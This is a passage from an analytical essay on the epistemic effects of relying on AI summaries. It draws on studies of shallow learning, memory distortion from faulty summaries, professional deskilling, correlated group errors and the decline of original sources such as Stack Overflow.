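Predictions can supply feedback later. The system might give an 80% chance that the switch-off will save the town at least £40,000 in its first year, and the council's accounts would eventually show whether it did. The prediction's Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.04 if it came true and 0.64 if it did not. One result is weak evidence, but results from several hundred towns would show whether the system's 80% predictions come true about 80% of the time. However, the easiest predictions to score would mostly be about money rather than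 crime.

### What do these measures cost, and do they last?

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, including sources with a bare answer added about 11 seconds to the task when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. If the same figures held for a system that was right 90% of the time, sources would add 22 minutes per hundred questions, and people would give six or seven more right answers. Most of these would come from people accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected. A compulsory wait of 30 seconds would add 50 minutes per hundred questions, and the forcing designs produced no overall gain in accuracy.

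People may also dislike the measures that protect them. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Participants who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its designs by user ratings might discard the ones that best prevent over-reliance. Users annoyed by a forced delay can also switch to a chatbot without one, so delays are easier to justify for a hospital's dosing tool than for everyday questions.

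It is unclear how long these effects last, because each experiment observed people in a single session, usually of less than half an hour. The setting also made a large difference, even within Kim and colleagues' work. Participants who thought aloud while using ChatGPT in a preliminary study opened sources for 64% of tasks, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The participants in Yazan and colleagues' study had a search button on every page, earned money for right answers and knew that an extension was recording their visits, so they probably checked more than they would at home. However, the maze experiments suggest that people take more care when more is at stake, so patients may be more careful than participants playing for 50 cents.

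A cue that appears rarely and is usually right seems more likely to keep people's attention than a notice under every answer. The yellow and red underlines appeared on about 6% of quotations, and nearly all of those were faulty. To test whether the attention lasts, researchers would have to follow people for months and record whether they still open the flagged sources after hundreds of unflagged ones.

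## What does long reliance on AI summaries do to what people know?

Long reliance on AI summaries may erode the knowledge people need to judge how far to trust them. The resident can test her chatbot with a question about leasing vans because she has done firms' accounts herself. If she hands that work to the chatbot for ten years, she may lose the knowledge she uses to check it. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on using language models well, points out that there are no long-term studies yet, so nobody knows how likely this is. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that lasted from an hour to a few months.

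### Learning from a summary

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either a language model or a web search, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used the language model felt they had learned less, and their advice was shorter, less factual and more generic (Melumad, 2025, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*). The difference remained even when both groups saw the same facts. Melumad and Yun conclude that people learn more deeply when they have to find the sources and fit them together themselves.

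The researchers also asked 1,501 evaluators to rate the advice without telling them how its writers had researched it. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the evaluators found the advice based on language models less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice based on web searches, and were less willing to follow it.

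Written advice is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because people may know more than they bother to write down. Participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that people with a personal stake might behave differently. Web search is also not always the right comparison. The resident would probably never have read five research literatures about street lights, so a shallow grasp of all five may be more than she would have had otherwise.

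Summaries may also help people remember facts. In two experiments, people who read AI-written summaries of historical topics scored higher on factual tests than people who read experts' blog posts or Wikipedia articles. This is consistent with Melumad and Yun, because a clear summary can help a reader remember what happened without preparing her to explain it or give advice about it.

### Can AI improve understanding?

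AI can also help people learn. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials of personalised learning aids built on language models, with 955 students. On average, the aids raised scores on tests of theoretical knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. But the results varied so much that the effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.81 to 1.88, and the review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. *The calculator analogy* reports that four larger meta-analyses from 2025 also found benefits on average. In one of them, the effects on students' autonomy were smaller and more fragile than those on knowledge and skills.

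How much students learn from working with AI seems to depend on how much of the thinking it leaves to them. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A second version of the chatbot gave hints that teachers had helped to design, rather than answers. Students who used it did 127% better in practice than students without AI, but only about as well on the exam. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to what students had learned.

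Students' sense of their own engagement can also be misleading. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more cognitive engagement but did worse on a test than those who studied in traditional ways.

An AI synthesis is closer to a chatbot that gives answers than to one that gives hints. A reader who wants to understand a subject can instead ask for questions to work through, or try to explain the subject before reading the answer. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes another option, in which students use AI to clarify a problem and find search terms, then check and revise the answer with a search engine.

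### Summaries of things people saw themselves

People also use AI to summarise meetings they attended and events they witnessed. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested how a mistake in such a summary affects memory. Participants watched a 25-second animated clip of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. One or two days later, they read a summary of the clip and answered 12 two-option questions. In half the summaries, the researchers had changed the road sign from stop to yield or the reverse.

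SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports an analysis of 328 people who had watched a clip. Among those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% picked the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. Asked whether it was day or night, 96.6% answered correctly, so people had not simply forgotten the clip.

TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* overstates the result when it concludes that more than half the sample ended up with a false memory. Only half the participants read a misleading summary, and some of them may never have noticed the sign and guessed. If some people gave whichever sign the summary mentioned and the rest answered from memory, the two percentages imply that about 39% followed the summary and the others were right about 73% of the time. Some of the 39% may have remembered the right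 sign but trusted the summary more. They would have made the same mistake by deferring to the summary, without any change in their memory.

Telling people that AI had written the summary did not protect them from its errors. Among those who read a misleading version, 46.3% were right when they believed an AI system wrote it and 43.4% when they believed a person did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's trust in AI was also unrelated to how well they resisted the error. Plausible mistakes seem to mislead readers whoever wrote them.

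Sim and colleagues also had ChatGPT and Gemini write 20 summaries of the clips, and 19 of them did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Such systems can therefore omit the main event in a short video, but two clips and one prompt are too few to estimate a general error rate. The memory experiment did not test omissions, so it cannot show whether people who read one of those 19 summaries would have forgotten the collision.

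Checking the text seems to help somewhat. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception of a police incident*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it. Their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, reports that errors in the AI-generated report distorted people's memory of the incident, and that actively reviewing the report gave partial protection. If the resident speaks at the council meeting and later receives AI-written minutes, she would do better to write down what she remembers before reading them, because afterwards her memory may no longer be an independent check on the minutes.

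### Have professionals lost skills?

The best-known measurement comes from Poland, where hospitals had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares only procedures done without the system. In the three months before hospitals introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

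The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study did not assign doctors to the AI system at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if the AI system caused the drop, the doctors may have become less attentive when it was off rather than less skilled, and attention might recover quickly. Spotting a growth on a screen is quite different from judging a summary of research, so the idea that lawyers or historians who read AI summaries will lose their skills in the same way is conjecture.

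*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani and colleagues, 2025) tested skills closer to those the resident needs. For a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed their judgments with an AI system. They were 21% more accurate with its help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without it had fallen by 15.3%. The sample is small, and people may have tired of the task, but the result is a reason to doubt that readers learn to spot false claims by watching an AI system do it.

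Surveys are weaker evidence. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about how they used AI at work and found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But people who think less about a task because a reliable system does it may still be able to do it themselves, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether their ability has declined.

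Training people to check more is not a simple remedy. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), which is about how people learn to check AI output, cites an American study in which a lesson in health media literacy made adults more sceptical of accurate news about cancer as well as inaccurate news.

### When everyone reads the same answer

A source can make a group's decisions less accurate even while it makes each member more accurate. Suppose nine councillors must judge whether a switch-off would save money. Each has an 80% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, so their majority vote will be correct about 98% of the time. If all nine instead adopt the conclusion of the same AI synthesis, which is right 90% of the time, each councillor becomes more accurate, but the majority vote is correct only 90% of the time because they are all wrong whenever the synthesis is wrong.

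This does not mean that councillors should avoid AI. If only two of the nine adopted the synthesis, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. Real councillors also read the same local newspaper and talk to each other, so they have less independence to lose than the example assumes. It may be best for some councillors to use AI while others consult the council's accounts or the lighting manager.

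In practice, the nine councillors would not all read the same text, because AI answers vary with the wording of a question and the opinions of the person asking. Sycophancy could even push their views further apart. But different systems often make the same mistakes, so nine different answers could still omit the same study. One advantage of shared errors is that a company that learns of one may be able to correct it for millions of readers at once.

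The sources that AI summaries draw on may also become less independent. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recent American news articles. An AI synthesis that cites five articles may therefore be repeating what another language model wrote.

### What happens to the original sources?

AI summaries draw on original work, and some of the people who publish that work depend on readers. The Pew Research Center (2025) examined the browsing of 900 American adults in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the search results*. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. When a summary appeared, they clicked on a link inside it in only 1% of visits. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question, so the summaries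 may not have caused the whole difference.

People may click less per search without exploring less overall. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studied how people who adopt language models move around the web. Adoption was associated with more exploration by individuals and a shift in which sites got their attention.

There is stronger evidence that people share less knowledge in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) examines Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on the site had fallen by about 25% relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. The remaining posts received about the same ratings as before, which suggests that the decline was not limited to poor posts.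 Much of language models' programming knowledge comes from training on sites like this one.

How much income a publisher loses when it loses readers depends on who pays for the work. A university study of street lights and crime does not rely on advertising, but the local newspaper that reports how the switch-off went in the next town often does. If that newspaper closed, later AI summaries could not include what its reporters would have found. This is a prediction based on incentives, and none of these studies measured publishers' income.

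### Would people notice that they understood less?

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that scientists who rely on AI may produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions. Researchers may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do. They may think they are exploring every promising hypothesis, when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also treat AI as objective, although its training data and its makers' choices reflect particular points of view. If a whole field adopts the same tools, it could become a "monoculture" that favours certain questions and methods and is more vulnerable to error.

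The existing experiments support only part of this argument. Melumad and Yun found shallower knowledge, but their participants reported learning less, so they seemed to realise it, which is close to the opposite of an illusion. People do seem to misjudge how much a summary influences them. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read AI summaries alongside user reviews, and most said they preferred the reviews. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it first. These experiments involved ordinary readers. Showing that AI had narrowed a scientific field would require comparing the field's questions and methods over many years.

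Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, warns of a loss that could occur even if every summary were accurate. He distinguishes reliable transmission, in which a source passes on true claims, from reflective justification, in which a person understands the reasons for them. He thinks language models can transmit claims reliably, but only people can justify them reflectively. He predicts that as AI becomes more reliable, people will have less reason to understand things for themselves, until too few can do the reflective work that everyone's knowledge depends on.

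Greater reliability plausibly weakens the incentive to understand, but that alone does not establish Hila's conclusion. The resident loses no understanding of sleep medicine by reading about it in an AI answer, because she had none. It would be a serious loss if criminologists stopped examining crime data themselves. Under Hila's own standard, a person who does not know the reasons for a claim can also evaluate the reliability of its source instead, so a resident who has tested her chatbot is doing part of the reflective work. The Turkish students' exam results fit the first step of his prediction, but nobody has tested whether the effect builds up across a society.

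Marchal and colleagues, at Google, put less weight on whether an AI system itself has reasons, and hold that it can give justified answers without understanding them as long as it reliably tracks the truth. They worry about systems that act with little human input, such as "archivists" that decide which knowledge stays easy to find. They warn that if such systems are poorly calibrated to human standards, people could lose skills and shared knowledge could undergo "epistemic drift". They also expect benefits, including tutoring adapted to each learner and wider access to specialist knowledge.

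To prevent these harms, Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to be competent, open to testing and epistemically virtuous. They also propose technical records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" that would protect people's ability to manage without AI. They present the proposal as an attempt to anticipate problems rather than as a finding, since it concerns systems that mostly do not exist yet. Parts of it would be fairly easy to test. For example, a hospital could randomly assign half of its doctors to work one day a week without AI, then compare the two groups' unaided work after a year.
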